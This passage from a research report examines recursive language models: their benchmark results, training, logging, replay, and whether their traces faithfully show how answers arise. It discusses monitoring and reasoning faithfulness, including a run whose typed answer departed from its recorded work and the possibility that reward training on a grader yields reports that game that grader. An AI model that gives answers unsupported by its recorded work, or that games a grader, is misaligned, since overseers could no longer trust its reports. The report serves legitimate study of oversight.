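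The cost of an RLM run varies widely. RLM runs had a lower median cost than base model runs but a higher mean cost, because in a few runs the model had trouble finding an answer and kept going. At depth 2, OOLONG questions cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Because costs can't be negative, at least one run must have cost more than $10. A person asking one question will probably pay less than the average, but a company asking thousands has to budget for the expensive runs.

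Running times also varied widely, and Zhang and colleagues caution that theirs depend heavily on the implementation. In a personal blog post, *Recursive Language Models reduce context rot and 2.5× accuracy on BrowseComp‑Plus*, tangbyron reports a smaller test in which a recursive language model was 2.5 times as accurate as an ordinary search agent but took 2.6 times as long.

### Long reasoning from a short question

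LongCoT-mini is a set of 500 problems made of linked sub-problems. A model can typically solve each sub-problem on its own but still lose track when working through the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the original benchmark paper, as a depth-1 RLM, first with the standard instructions and then with added hints on how to split up the problems.

| | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
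|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| As an RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| As an RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the overall score rose, but scores in maths and computer science collapsed. Zhang and Khattab read the traces for *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* and found that most of the failed runs had timed out because the model tried to solve a step by brute force and crashed its programming session. The developer Raymond Weitekamp had found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and different RLM software. In his test, the overall score rose from 13.0 to 45.4 percent, but maths reached only 6.3 percent and computer science 4.0 percent.

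Zhang and Khattab had Claude Code read the failed runs overnight and write the hints, which describe the linked structure of the problems, work through an invented example and warn against brute force. The RLM then repeated the same benchmark and scored 65.6. Its earlier failures on those problems had shaped the hints, so it could score lower on new ones. Claude Code also wrote similar hints for GPT-5.2 without the scaffold. Those hints went through more rounds of revision but generally lowered its scores, so hints alone do not account for the RLM's improvement.

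It is less clear that sub-calls improve scores. Zhang and Khattab acknowledge the benchmark creators' point that a coding environment inflates scores in chess and logic, because a program can solve such problems directly. Chess and logic also showed the largest gains. The comparison does not include a depth-0 run, with code but no sub-calls, which would have separated the effect of code from that of sub-calls.

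Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, found similar weaknesses in January 2026 with GPT-5-mini as the model. Its post *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026* compares the RLM with the plain model on four tasks. The RLM scored higher on questions about long inputs and on exact copying of text, but significantly lower on difficult maths problems, even though both versions had Python and the same mathematical libraries and the RLM could have worked exactly as the plain model did. The RLM also scored lower on web research until the researchers told it to divide each question among sub-calls that could search the web. Prime Intellect, which had made RLMs a major focus of its research, attributes the maths result to models having overfitted to the standard Python tool and predicts that training with the RLM scaffold will fix it.

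### An independent reproduction

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran the published RLM software with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Each condition had 20 samples and was run once.

| | S-NIAH, DeepSeek | S-NIAH, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
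| RLM, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

The strongest result is DeepSeek's drop on S-NIAH from 20 correct answers to 14. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Most of the differences between depth 1 and depth 2 are only one or two questions, too few to support Wang's general claim that deeper recursion makes models "overthink".

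An appendix to Wang's paper weakens what looks like the strongest result for RLMs, DeepSeek's gain on OOLONG from 0 to 42.1, which Wang presents as confirmation of the original finding. When Wang inspected the run that scored 0, the model had found the answers but explained them at length instead of using the required form, such as "Answer: number". A different scoring rule might have given the model a high score without an RLM. Wang attributes the problem to "recursive abstraction", although that run involved no recursion.

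Formatting errors also lowered the RLM scores. The logs show several kinds of failure, and in one of them Kimi returned a line of Python that would print the answer when it should have returned the answer itself. OOLONG scores in every condition of this study therefore reflect how well the model followed the required format as well as how well it reasoned.

The inputs were also short. Wang used OOLONG texts of between 1,024 and 65,536 tokens, compared with 131,000 in the original experiment, and took the first 20 that qualified. Prime Intellect sampled OOLONG at random because its data is sorted by size. If the portion Wang used is sorted the same way, most of the texts came from the short end of the range, where even Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for RLMs. Kimi's score of 86.6 without any scaffold fits with this. Wang's results are a good reason to avoid using an RLM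 on a text that the model can already read, but they are a poor test of how an RLM handles texts too long for the model to read.

Recursion increased running times. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per question on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi took as long as 545.5 seconds. Between depths 1 and 2, DeepSeek's time nearly quadrupled even though its token use fell from 25,200 to 20,100, so the slowdown did not come from processing more text. Part of the delay comes from calls that wait for one another. Running them in parallel would remove some of it, but not where one call needs another's answer.

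### Training a model to recurse

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to act as the root of an RLM. To test the effect of such training, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 long-document tasks and recorded 2,250 runs. They removed runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, and corrected common mistakes in the rest, such as misuse of `FINAL`. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to reproduce the larger model's output at each root turn.

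The training took 48 hours on one H100 chip or its equivalent. Across the four main benchmarks, none of which supplied training tasks, the model's score as an RLM rose by a median of 28 percent relative to its score before training, and its runs became more than three times faster. Zhang and colleagues did not train the model on sub-calls, because they considered answering one to be ordinary question answering and managing the session to be the difficult part. Some of the gain probably comes from the model learning the conventions of the scaffold. The researchers note that fixing mistakes in the training data greatly improved performance.

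A separate experiment used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to good scores on its attempts at a task. Here the task was to find and reproduce a particular one of several similar passages in a long text. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained as an RLM on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two target passages, and it also improved on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight. An ordinary model would have to process inputs far longer than any it had trained on, but the root of an RLM receives much the same input in both cases, a note about the length of the text and short pieces of output.

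Yang and colleagues studied a related advantage in their own kind of recursive model and tried to isolate its cause. They trained small six-layer networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10. Both networks learned from the same working, but one read all of it as a single chain of thought and the other read only the frame for the current sub-problem.

With enough training data, both models were nearly perfect on new expressions of the kinds they had trained on. This matches the theory, because a chain-of-thought model can pick out the current frame from the full text with only a small, fixed increase in size. Their results differed when the working ran longer than the 595-token limit used in training.

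| Length of working, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The answer is one of ten digits, so a score near 10 percent is about what guessing would get.

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a model which sees everything can learn the wrong rule. Write $x$ for the whole text so far and $\Pi(x)$ for the current frame, and suppose the correct next token depends only on $\Pi(x)$. Assume that training finds the shortest rule that fits the data, where "shortest" means taking the fewest bits to describe. Let $\hat{f}$ be a rule that fits when it reads the whole text, and $\hat{g}$ the shortest one that fits when it reads only frames. Their theorem states that if $\hat{f}$ is shorter than $\hat{g}$, then for some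 training text $x$

$$\hat{f}(\Pi(x)) \neq \hat{f}(x).$$

The model solves a sub-problem correctly inside the training text but gets the same sub-problem wrong when it appears alone. The proof is by contradiction. If $\hat{f}$ gave the same answers on the bare frames, it would be a rule that works on frames alone and is shorter than $\hat{g}$, but $\hat{g}$ is the shortest such rule.

To check that this happens in practice, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a value from deep in the working always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought network scored 7.0 percent on the test and gave the planted value 92.7 percent of the time. The recursive network had no access to that value in the frame where it needed the answer, and it scored 87.3 percent.

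This is convincing for small networks and for sub-problems that are self-contained. The benefit depends on the frame holding everything relevant. In the supplier contracts, a clause may use a term that the company defined in another agreement, and a call given only the clause would lack that definition. The recursive network also had its working split up correctly in advance. Its accuracy still fell in the longest group, where some frames were longer than any in training.

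### Does the strategy carry over to other tasks?

In July 2026 Zhang and Khattab extended the argument to scaffolds for large models, in a post titled *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*. Their thesis, as shashikant86, in *RLM Code*, describes it, is that a model can generalise because of how its scaffold divides the work, and not only because of more training on more tasks. (The developer behind *RLM Code* promotes RLM software of that name.)

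Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, explains how a strategy learned on one task can work on another with the same structure. The scaffold keeps each call short and familiar and hides the details of the task from the root, so the two tasks look alike to the root. Ben Burtenshaw tested this by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on lists of trivia questions 32,000 tokens long. Hurley reports that the skill carried over to lists of 256,000 tokens and to sorting spam in inputs of 128,000 tokens.

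The same mechanism could carry a strategy over to a task where it fails. Suppose a model has learned to add up the totals from each batch to count the contracts that allow termination without notice. If the company then asks how many different suppliers it has, this method counts a supplier twice when its contracts fall into two batches. Hurley built two similar tasks from a collection of emails. One asked how many messages had a certain property, and the other asked how many different people had sent them. Hurley used the tasks to compare a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained for RLM use.

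In Hurley's first attempt, the trained model got everything wrong, and in a later one both models counted the senders perfectly. Hurley then ran 13 matched pairs of tasks twice, changing only the random seed. Compared with the base model, the trained model did worse on the sender count relative to the message count, by 8 points in one run and 46 in the other. Each model double-counted twice in 13 tasks in one run and once in the other. Hurley concludes that the data neither show the harm nor rule it out, partly because the study didn't measure whether the root treated the two counting tasks alike.

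### Newer models and use in products

Most of these tests used models that are old by the standards of October 2026. The most detailed results for newer models come from *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*, by Harvey, a vendor of AI software for law firms. The task is much like the one with the supplier contracts. Harvey created synthetic data rooms (the document collections that lawyers examine before one company buys another) with up to 5,000 documents and 80 million tokens. An AI system had to write a report on the risks, and a language model graded the report against hundreds of criteria.

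Harvey says that seven models met 23.3 percent of the criteria on average with ordinary search and reading tools, and 62.4 percent as the root of a depth-1 RLM. The RLM cost more for six of the seven. For the other, Anthropic's Opus 5, the cost fell from about $18 to about $7 per data room because a smaller model did most of the reading, and the score rose by 35 points.

The gain seems to come largely from reading more. No run with the ordinary tools covered more than 1 percent of a data room, while most RLM runs covered nearly all of it. Claude Code with Opus 5 met 24.6 percent of the criteria, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol met 12.0 percent. Both stopped reading early, and neither started sub-agents, although both could. But Harvey gave them only a minimal instruction, so the comparison does not show how they would do if told to go through every folder.

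Changing the root model while keeping the sub-agents fixed moved the score by about 38 points, while changing the sub-agents moved it by only about 8. Yet with Opus 5 as the root, the root accounted for only 3.8 percent of the input tokens. Harvey therefore trained only the root. Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen3.5 model's score from 29.9 to 63.0 percent on data rooms outside its training set, and the share of each room it covered rose from 62 to 96 percent. The grader's score was both the training reward and the measure of success, so some of the improvement could reflect reports that suit the grader better than a lawyer.

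Extra depth also hurt performance when Harvey compared depths 1 and 2 on 14 data rooms with the untrained Qwen3.5 model. Depth 2 lowered the average score by 19 points, and in four cases the depth-2 run read documents but never wrote a report. With another model, GLM-5.2, many depth-2 runs did not finish in time.

Harvey presents this as research and does not describe an RLM handling clients' deals. Most of the use that companies and projects document is in tools for developers. DSPy, an open-source library for building programs around language models, includes an RLM module, which its *RLM* page recommends for material too large or too messy to put in a prompt. Hurley mentions Prime Agent, a coding agent from Prime Intellect that applies the RLM approach to existing open models without special training. Weitekamp has used the DSPy module as a memory system. According to AI Engineer (2026),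 a conference site, he reported 87.2 percent with Gemini 3 Flash on LongMemEval, a test of recall over long conversation histories. A variant that added structured notes reached 89.8 percent.

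## What record does a recursive run leave?

With default settings, an RLM run returns an answer and keeps no full trace of how it got there. Zhang and colleagues' package records the trace only if the programmer passes it a logger, according to *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the PyPI page for the package's June 2026 release. If the logger has no output folder, it holds the trace in memory, and the trace is lost when the program closes unless someone saves it first.

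A recursive run leaves a fairly detailed record if it has a logger and a folder to write to. The documentation for the software, RLM, shows a file with one line per turn of the root. The table compares that format with what a reader would ideally want.

| Part of a full trace | In the documented log |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, for the root and the sub-calls |
| Code | Yes |
| Printed output and error messages | Yes |
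| Returned answers | Yes, with the name of the model that gave each one |
| Variables | No field for them |
| Timing | A timestamp and a duration for each turn, none for single sub-calls |
| Parent links | Each sub-call appears inside the turn that started it |

### From the answer back to the source

Suppose a lawyer wants to know why contract 217 is on the depth-2 run's final list. She starts from the variable that the root returned and finds the line of code that added 217 to it. That line used the reply from the batch call for contracts 211 to 220, which used the reply from a leaf. The leaf's prompt contains contract 217 in full, and its reply cites clause 14, which she then reads.

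The scaffold recorded every link in this path except the last, because the clause number comes from the leaf's output. If she doesn't trust that number, she can check it by reading 4,000 tokens, which takes about 12 minutes. At depth 1, the recorded path would end at a batch of ten contracts, which would take two hours to read. Smaller leaves therefore make an answer easier to trace, whatever their effect on accuracy.

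If the root model types its answer instead of returning a variable, a reader can't trace that answer back to the sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users from a set of 787 trivia questions. On its first turn it sorted the questions with sub-calls, found 131 users who qualified, and stored the list of pairs in a variable. It then regenerated the list several times. When the scaffold finally asked for an answer, the model typed out a wrong one instead of returning the variable. A reader can trace the stored pairs to the sub-call replies behind them, but not the answer the user received.

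If a model reads all 300 contracts in one call and writes that contract 217 allows termination without notice, nothing in its chain of thought records which passage it used. The model may cite clause 14, but that is only its own claim, and it had all 300 contracts available when it made it. In a recursive run, each leaf's prompt shows which contracts that leaf received, so a leaf that never received contract 218 cannot have confused it with 217. The leaf can still draw on its training, as GPT-5 did when it guessed the name of the stew in the festival question. The prompt also doesn't show which of the passages in it the leaf used.

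### What is missing or hard to recover

The root receives only the beginning of what its code prints. If the log keeps the full printout, a reader may see a warning near the end and assume the root received it too. The reader can check the root's next prompt, which contains the shortened version. If the log keeps only the shortened version, the rest is lost unless it also appears in a sub-call's reply.

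Variables change during a run, and a log without a field for them doesn't show how. Session records from RLM Code, a tool published by Superagentic AI, include the variables' final state. But if a loop writes 300 values to `reply`, the final state holds only the last one. The log still has all 300 replies, but to recover a running count from halfway through the loop, a reader would have to execute the code again with those replies. The package also has a setting that keeps a session open from one question to the next, so a variable may have been set in an earlier run with a separate log.

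When a model is closed, the record of a run omits part of its reasoning. In the main experiments, GPT-5 reasoned before it wrote each piece of code, and OpenAI does not give customers the full text of that reasoning. The traces contain the code and its comments, but don't show which other ways of splitting the task GPT-5 considered or why it dropped them.

The log can also lose the order of parallel calls. Zhang and colleagues ran their sub-calls one after another, so the log listed them in the order they ran. The package now lets sub-calls run in parallel, and the documented format has no timestamps for single sub-calls. The order hardly matters for 300 independent contract questions, but it does matter if the calls can change something they share. If two sub-calls write to the same file, the later one overwrites the earlier one, and a log without timestamps does not show which came later.

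### Standards and viewers

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for logging what software does, provides a more general way to record nested calls. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation, its start and end times, and the span that started it. A call tree maps directly onto a tree of spans, and the times show the order of the calls, which the RLM log lacks.

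OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add standard names for what such a span contains for language model operations, including the model, its settings and the number of tokens. Recording the text of the messages is opt-in, so by default the record of the depth-2 contract run would consist of times and token counts for 331 calls, with no text from the contracts or replies. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required tools that capture prompts to let users turn the capture off, and gave privacy and data size among the reasons. Both reasons apply to 1.2 million tokens of confidential contracts. A company that leaves the text out can still find a slow or expensive call, but it can't use the record to trace an answer to a contract clause.

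The conventions also assume agents with distinct roles. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, advises giving every agent its own name and having the calling agent record the handoff. This suits a team of a planner, a researcher and a writer. But a loop that makes 300 identical calls produces 300 indistinguishable agents. The helpful label would be the contract number, which the scaffold would have to extract from code that the root wrote during the run.

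The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are not settled yet. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release there by August 21. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for the old name finds nothing in newer logs. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens, which shows how much hidden reasoning there was but not what it contained.

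Several viewers are designed specifically for recursive runs. The RLM package's viewer draws each model call as a node and shows how context flows between them. The *Log Viewer* in fast-rlm, an independent implementation, prints a summary first. Its example summary lists 42 log entries, five runs including the root, a maximum depth of 2 and a total cost of about three cents. The depth shows whether a call to `rlm_query` actually started a second loop, which can't be determined from the root's code. Superagentic AI's *Observability* describes how to send a run's events to OpenTelemetry and several commercial services.

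### How long it takes to read

A viewer makes a trace easier to navigate, but somebody still has to read it. The reading times below assume 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute.

| What a person reads in the contract example | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 returned answers of 50 tokens each | 15,000 | 45 minutes |
| The twelve contracts on the final list | 48,000 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
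| All 300 contracts | 1,200,000 | 60 hours |

Reading only the answers is feasible at 45 minutes, but it reveals few kinds of error. A reader can spot a reply that contradicts itself or ignores the question. Finding a wrong "no" still requires the full 60 hours of reading, or a sample of it.

The raw log is longer than the material in it, because each prompt to the root repeats the history so far. If each turn adds $c$ tokens, the prompts of $k$ turns add up to

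$$c + 2c + \dots + kc = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}\,c.$$

Ten turns of 2,000 tokens produce 110,000 tokens of logged prompts, of which 20,000 are new. A good viewer would hide the repeats.

The contract example is not extreme. In query 212 of OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder made 382 sub-calls in a single step while comparing two categories of trivia question. Its correct runs on OOLONG averaged about 500 sub-calls. If each reply is 50 tokens long, a person would need 57 minutes to read 382 of them and about 75 minutes to read 500. Running all of query 212 cost $0.38.

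Someone who read those 382 replies would also miss the run's main weakness, which is that the loop stopped after at most 1,000 of the 3,182 questions. Each reply concerned only the questions in its own prompt, so none could show where the loop stopped. A reader with ten minutes should probably use them to check the root's code for what each loop covers and what the program does when a call fails.

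The code alone can't fully account for the number of calls either. The loop that Zhang and colleagues print handles 30 questions at a time and falls back on one call per question if a batch fails. If every batch took one call and none failed, the loop would make 34 calls. The other 348 could come from failed batches, from a batch function that makes several calls, or from the three other blocks of code that the model ran in the same step. A log would settle this if it linked each sub-call to the block that started it, and not only to the turn.

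### Replaying a run

If a trace is incomplete, running the system again might fill the gaps. *RVLM* (Mayumu, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the RLM to medical images. A model writes code to crop and compare scans and sends them to sub-calls that describe what they show. The log contains each prompt, the code, the output with the sub-calls' replies, and the inputs to the final report. The paper argues that anyone with the same model weights, inputs and session state can replay a run exactly, because the session is a deterministic Python interpreter.

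That reason applies only to the code, not to the model that writes it. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same weights and prompt therefore give the same probabilities, but not necessarily the same token. A different token on the first turn can lead to a different program, and the session state then differs too.

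The software can instead take the most probable token every time. This removes the deliberate randomness, but a little accidental randomness remains. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the software takes.

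With a hosted model, the user can't keep the weights fixed either. A provider can release a new version under an old name and later retire the version that produced the run. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested (e.g. "gpt-4") and the model that responded (e.g. "gpt-4-0613"). It also has a field for the seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result.

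Mayumu and colleagues used a hosted model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their repeat runs varied. Of 16 runs on the brain scans of two patients, 10 finished, nine of them for the same patient. All nine reported a mass outside the brain tissue, seven suggested a tumour grade, six offered alternative diagnoses, and two noted that the side of the head was unclear. For the other patient, Mayumu and colleagues credit the system with spotting a "dural tail", a sign typical of this kind of tumour, but their sample report for that patient does not mention one. The two outputs list different running times, so they probably come from different runs.

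These were independent runs, not attempts at an exact replay, so they don't refute the claim under its stated conditions. They show that using the same scans is not enough to reproduce a run, although elsewhere in the paper Mayumu and colleagues make identical inputs the only condition. Longer runs are harder to repeat. If each call in the 331-call contract run had a 99 percent chance of producing the same text word for word, independently of the others, the whole run would repeat about 3.6 percent of the time ($0.99^{331} \approx 0.036$). Many of the differences would be harmless, such as "Yes." in place of "Yes".

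A more limited replay is possible, in which a program executes the logged code again and supplies the logged reply wherever the code calls a model. This recovers the overwritten variables and tests whether the code counted correctly, if the code doesn't depend on the clock, the internet or random numbers. It can't test whether the leaf was right about clause 14, because the leaf never runs again. The session replay in RLM Code is simpler and lets a user step through the recorded states.

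### What human reviewers can do with it

Mayumu and colleagues describe three levels at which people could review a run. A clinician or an engineer can open a named variable and read what the model reported about one scan. A clinician can read a finished PDF report, which carries a notice that an AI system wrote it. An expert can change the code and run it again, for example with a different crop of the image.

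The paper does not test whether clinicians can do any of this. It covers two brain patients and one chest patient, and it acknowledges that no board-certified radiologists have evaluated the outputs in a controlled study. A fair test would give radiologists finished runs, some with planted errors, and compare how many errors they catch with and without the trace. The PDF needs such a test most, because another model call sorts the findings into its sections, so the people least likely to read Python would be reading a model's rewriting of the record.

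The radiologist's original report on the chest patient described clear lungs, surgical clips over the left breast and old rib fractures. The system's report described abnormal markings throughout both lungs, and none of its five sections mentioned the clips or the old fractures. A reviewer who doubts the markings can trace them to the sub-call that described the lungs and compare its reply with the image. There may be no variable that mentions the fractures, so the reviewer might find them only by looking at the X-ray.

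## Does the record show why the answer came out as it did?

Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3-Coder typed out a wrong list of user pairs. The trace is full of careful work that did not produce that answer. The root model had stored all 8,515 pairs of the 131 qualifying users in a variable and tried to return it, but the scaffold did not accept the attempt. The model then rebuilt the list with new sub-calls five times before it typed an answer of its own.

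The trace records every step, but its faithfulness is low. Someone who skimmed it would assume that the sub-calls sorted the questions, the code paired the users, and the person asking received the result. A careful reader can catch the problem because the typed answer differs from the stored list. If the answer had been a single word, it could have matched the stored result by coincidence, and the trace would have shown no sign of a problem.

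The record leaves the reason for an answer in doubt only when a model, rather than code, turns the replies into that answer. If code adds up 300 replies and returns the total, rerunning the code confirms where the total came from. But when a model reads a printed reply and then writes an answer, the log shows what the model read and wrote, not whether the reply led to the answer. The same gap exists within each leaf call, between the prompt the model reads and the reply it writes.

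### Changing one sub-answer

One way to test whether a sub-answer affected the final answer is to change it, rerun everything that depended on it, and count how often the final answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a version of this test for a single agent's trace, which replaces one step with a thought that contradicts it and lets the agent continue from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) starts from failed runs and looks for a step whose replacement makes the run succeed. It relies on a log of which steps used which earlier outputs.

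Both methods treat a run as one sequence of steps, but their approach also works well for a call tree. To test the leaf for contract 217 in the depth-2 run, a tester would change its "yes" to "no", then rerun the rest of its batch call and the rest of the root call. The other 299 leaves and 29 batch calls can keep their logged replies. If the root call then starts new sub-calls, a real model must answer those too.

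Models vary from run to run, so the tester also needs reruns in which nothing changes. The effect of sub-answer $i$ is then

$$E_i = P(\text{answer changes} \mid i \text{ altered}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{nothing altered}).$$

If the answer changes in 14 of 20 altered reruns and in 3 of 20 unaltered ones, the effect is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. Testing all 300 leaves with 20 altered reruns each would take 12,000 calls, compared with 331 for the original run, so a tester would normally test only a sample of them.

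*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo, an edit that preserves meaning and so should not change the answer. The contract code from earlier counts a reply only if it begins with "yes", so rewording "Yes, under clause 14" as "Clause 14 allows it" would drop the contract from the list. The placebo would show that the answer depends on the wording of the leaf's reply rather than its meaning.

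The same paper also requires the answer to change in the right way. A program computes what the new answer should be after the altered value passes through the remaining steps, and the model's answer counts only if it matches. In the run with the 131 users, for example, reclassifying one user as unqualified should remove exactly 130 pairs. If the answer lost a different set of pairs, it would have changed without following the recorded work. The paper applies its test to all traces, including those like this one where the original answer was wrong.

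### When the answer stays the same

Suppose the company only wants to know whether either of two contracts allows termination without notice, and both leaves reply "yes". One root runs code that returns "yes" if at least one reply is "yes". Another root ignores the replies and types "yes" because the wording of the company's question seemed to suggest that answer.

| Replies after the edit | Root that uses the replies | Root that ignores them |
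|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes (no edit) | Yes | Yes |
| No, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, no | Yes | Yes |
| No, no | No | Yes |

Changing one reply at a time does not change either root's answer. The root that uses the replies needs only one "yes", so if one reply is changed, the other still produces the same answer. A tester must change both replies together to tell the two roots apart. With twelve "yes" replies among 300, a tester would have to change all twelve at once, and one who did not know how the root combined the replies might have to try many groups.

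A root can also detect the altered reply and correct it. Zhang and colleagues' hints for the LongCoT-mini problems instruct the root to check every sub-answer, for example by making a second sub-call with the same question and accepting the value only if both agree. If they disagree, the root should send the question out again. These checks would probably remove a planted error, leaving the final answer unchanged. The answer could also be unchanged because the root ignored the reply, so the tester has to look at what the root did after the edit as well as at the final answer.

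### An early test of separate calls

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran tests of this kind before RLMs existed. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares three ways of getting a model to reason before it answers a multiple-choice question. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four datasets.

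In two of the methods, the model worked in a single context, either writing an ordinary chain of thought or writing out sub-questions and answering them as it went. In the third, factored decomposition, the model listed sub-questions and answered each one in a fresh context. It then updated the list, filling earlier answers into later sub-questions, until it had the information it needed. A final call received the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers. These calls form a small tree, although a fixed procedure made them rather than code the model wrote.

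For the question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", the sub-answers are the years the bands formed, 1996 and 2004. If someone changes 1996 to 2006, a model that relies on the sub-answers should switch from "yes" to "no". Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model plant mistakes like this in the recorded reasoning. They also cut the reasoning short at each step to see how early the model settled on its answer, and added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer.

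| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, percent | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake, percent | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Points of accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that separate contexts give the most faithful reasoning. Most of the increase in sensitivity to planted mistakes, however, comes from the sub-question format, which raises it from 9.6 to 28.7 percent even in one context. Separate contexts add about five points to that, but they help far more with the suggested answer, where they cut the loss from 29.1 to 9.2 points. The reasoning samples never mentioned the user's suggestion, so a reader of the trace would not have known that it influenced the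 answer.

Another bias test showed no clear difference between the methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right choice was always "A". Accuracy then fell by 1.2 points with a chain of thought and by 2.8 with sub-questions answered in one context. It rose by 2.1 with sub-questions answered in separate contexts, and they attributed the rise to noise.

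The planted-mistake figures also have two weaknesses. The model wrote the rest of its reasoning afresh after each mistake, so it could correct the mistake, and the measure would then count the model as having ignored its reasoning. The questions were also fairly easy. The model got 72.8 percent right with no reasoning and no examples, so it may not have needed its reasoning on many of them, even if it wrote that reasoning down honestly.

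Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought, which means about 30 percent more wrong answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, factored decomposition scored 85.7 percent, below the model's 88.0 percent with examples and no reasoning. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, then asked them again when it got no answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether the trade-off would remain after training for decomposition.

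At least one later result suggests that splitting a problem into separate calls need not lower accuracy on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 hints like those that helped the RLM on LongCoT-mini but kept it in one context, and its score fell from 38.7 to 28.6 percent. They say the model got confused without a way to isolate the sub-problems, but the RLM could also run code, which may explain part of the difference. They did not measure whether separate calls made the reasoning more faithful.

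### What a separate call keeps out

If the company adds "we're fairly sure 217 allows it" to its question, but the sub-call's prompt contains only the contract and a neutral question, the remark cannot influence the sub-call's answer. A reader can check whether the remark was passed on by searching for it in the 300 logged prompts.

But the root decides what goes into those prompts. The contract code passes `question + context[i]` to each leaf, so if the remark is part of `question`, the loop copies it into all 300 prompts. A root can also introduce its own bias by writing "confirm that contract 217 allows termination without notice". Radhakrishnan and colleagues limit their prediction about isolation to cases where the sub-questions leave out whatever might bias the answer.

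In factored decomposition, the call that combines the answers also sees the user's suggestion, because it receives the original question. It can then give less weight to sub-answers that contradict the suggestion, which may account for some of the 9.2 points still lost when the contexts are separate.

Isolation also doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. GPT-5 supplied the name of the stew in the festival question before it read any document. If a root already has a likely answer, it can send out sub-calls, receive replies that agree, and give the same answer it would have given without them. A tester could check for this by changing the name in the source document and in the replies. A root that still returned the original name would be answering from memory.

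Sub-calls can be designed in a way that makes one part of a run easier to explain and another part harder. The LongCoT-mini hints instruct the root to copy verified values word for word into later prompts and to assemble the final answer only by looking up stored values. If the root obeys, code connects the sub-answers to the final answer, and a reader can verify each connection. The same hints instruct each sub-call to return "ONLY the final value. No prose, no derivation." A reader can then show that the final answer depends on a particular value without finding any stated reason for that value.

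*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines two measures that can be applied to such a reply. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A reply of "14" is perfectly legible but has no coverage. Any capable language model can be prompted to score the text, which makes the method practical for thousands of replies. However, it was designed for chains of thought, and a high score would not show that the reasoning produced the answer.

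### When the reasoning has to be in the text

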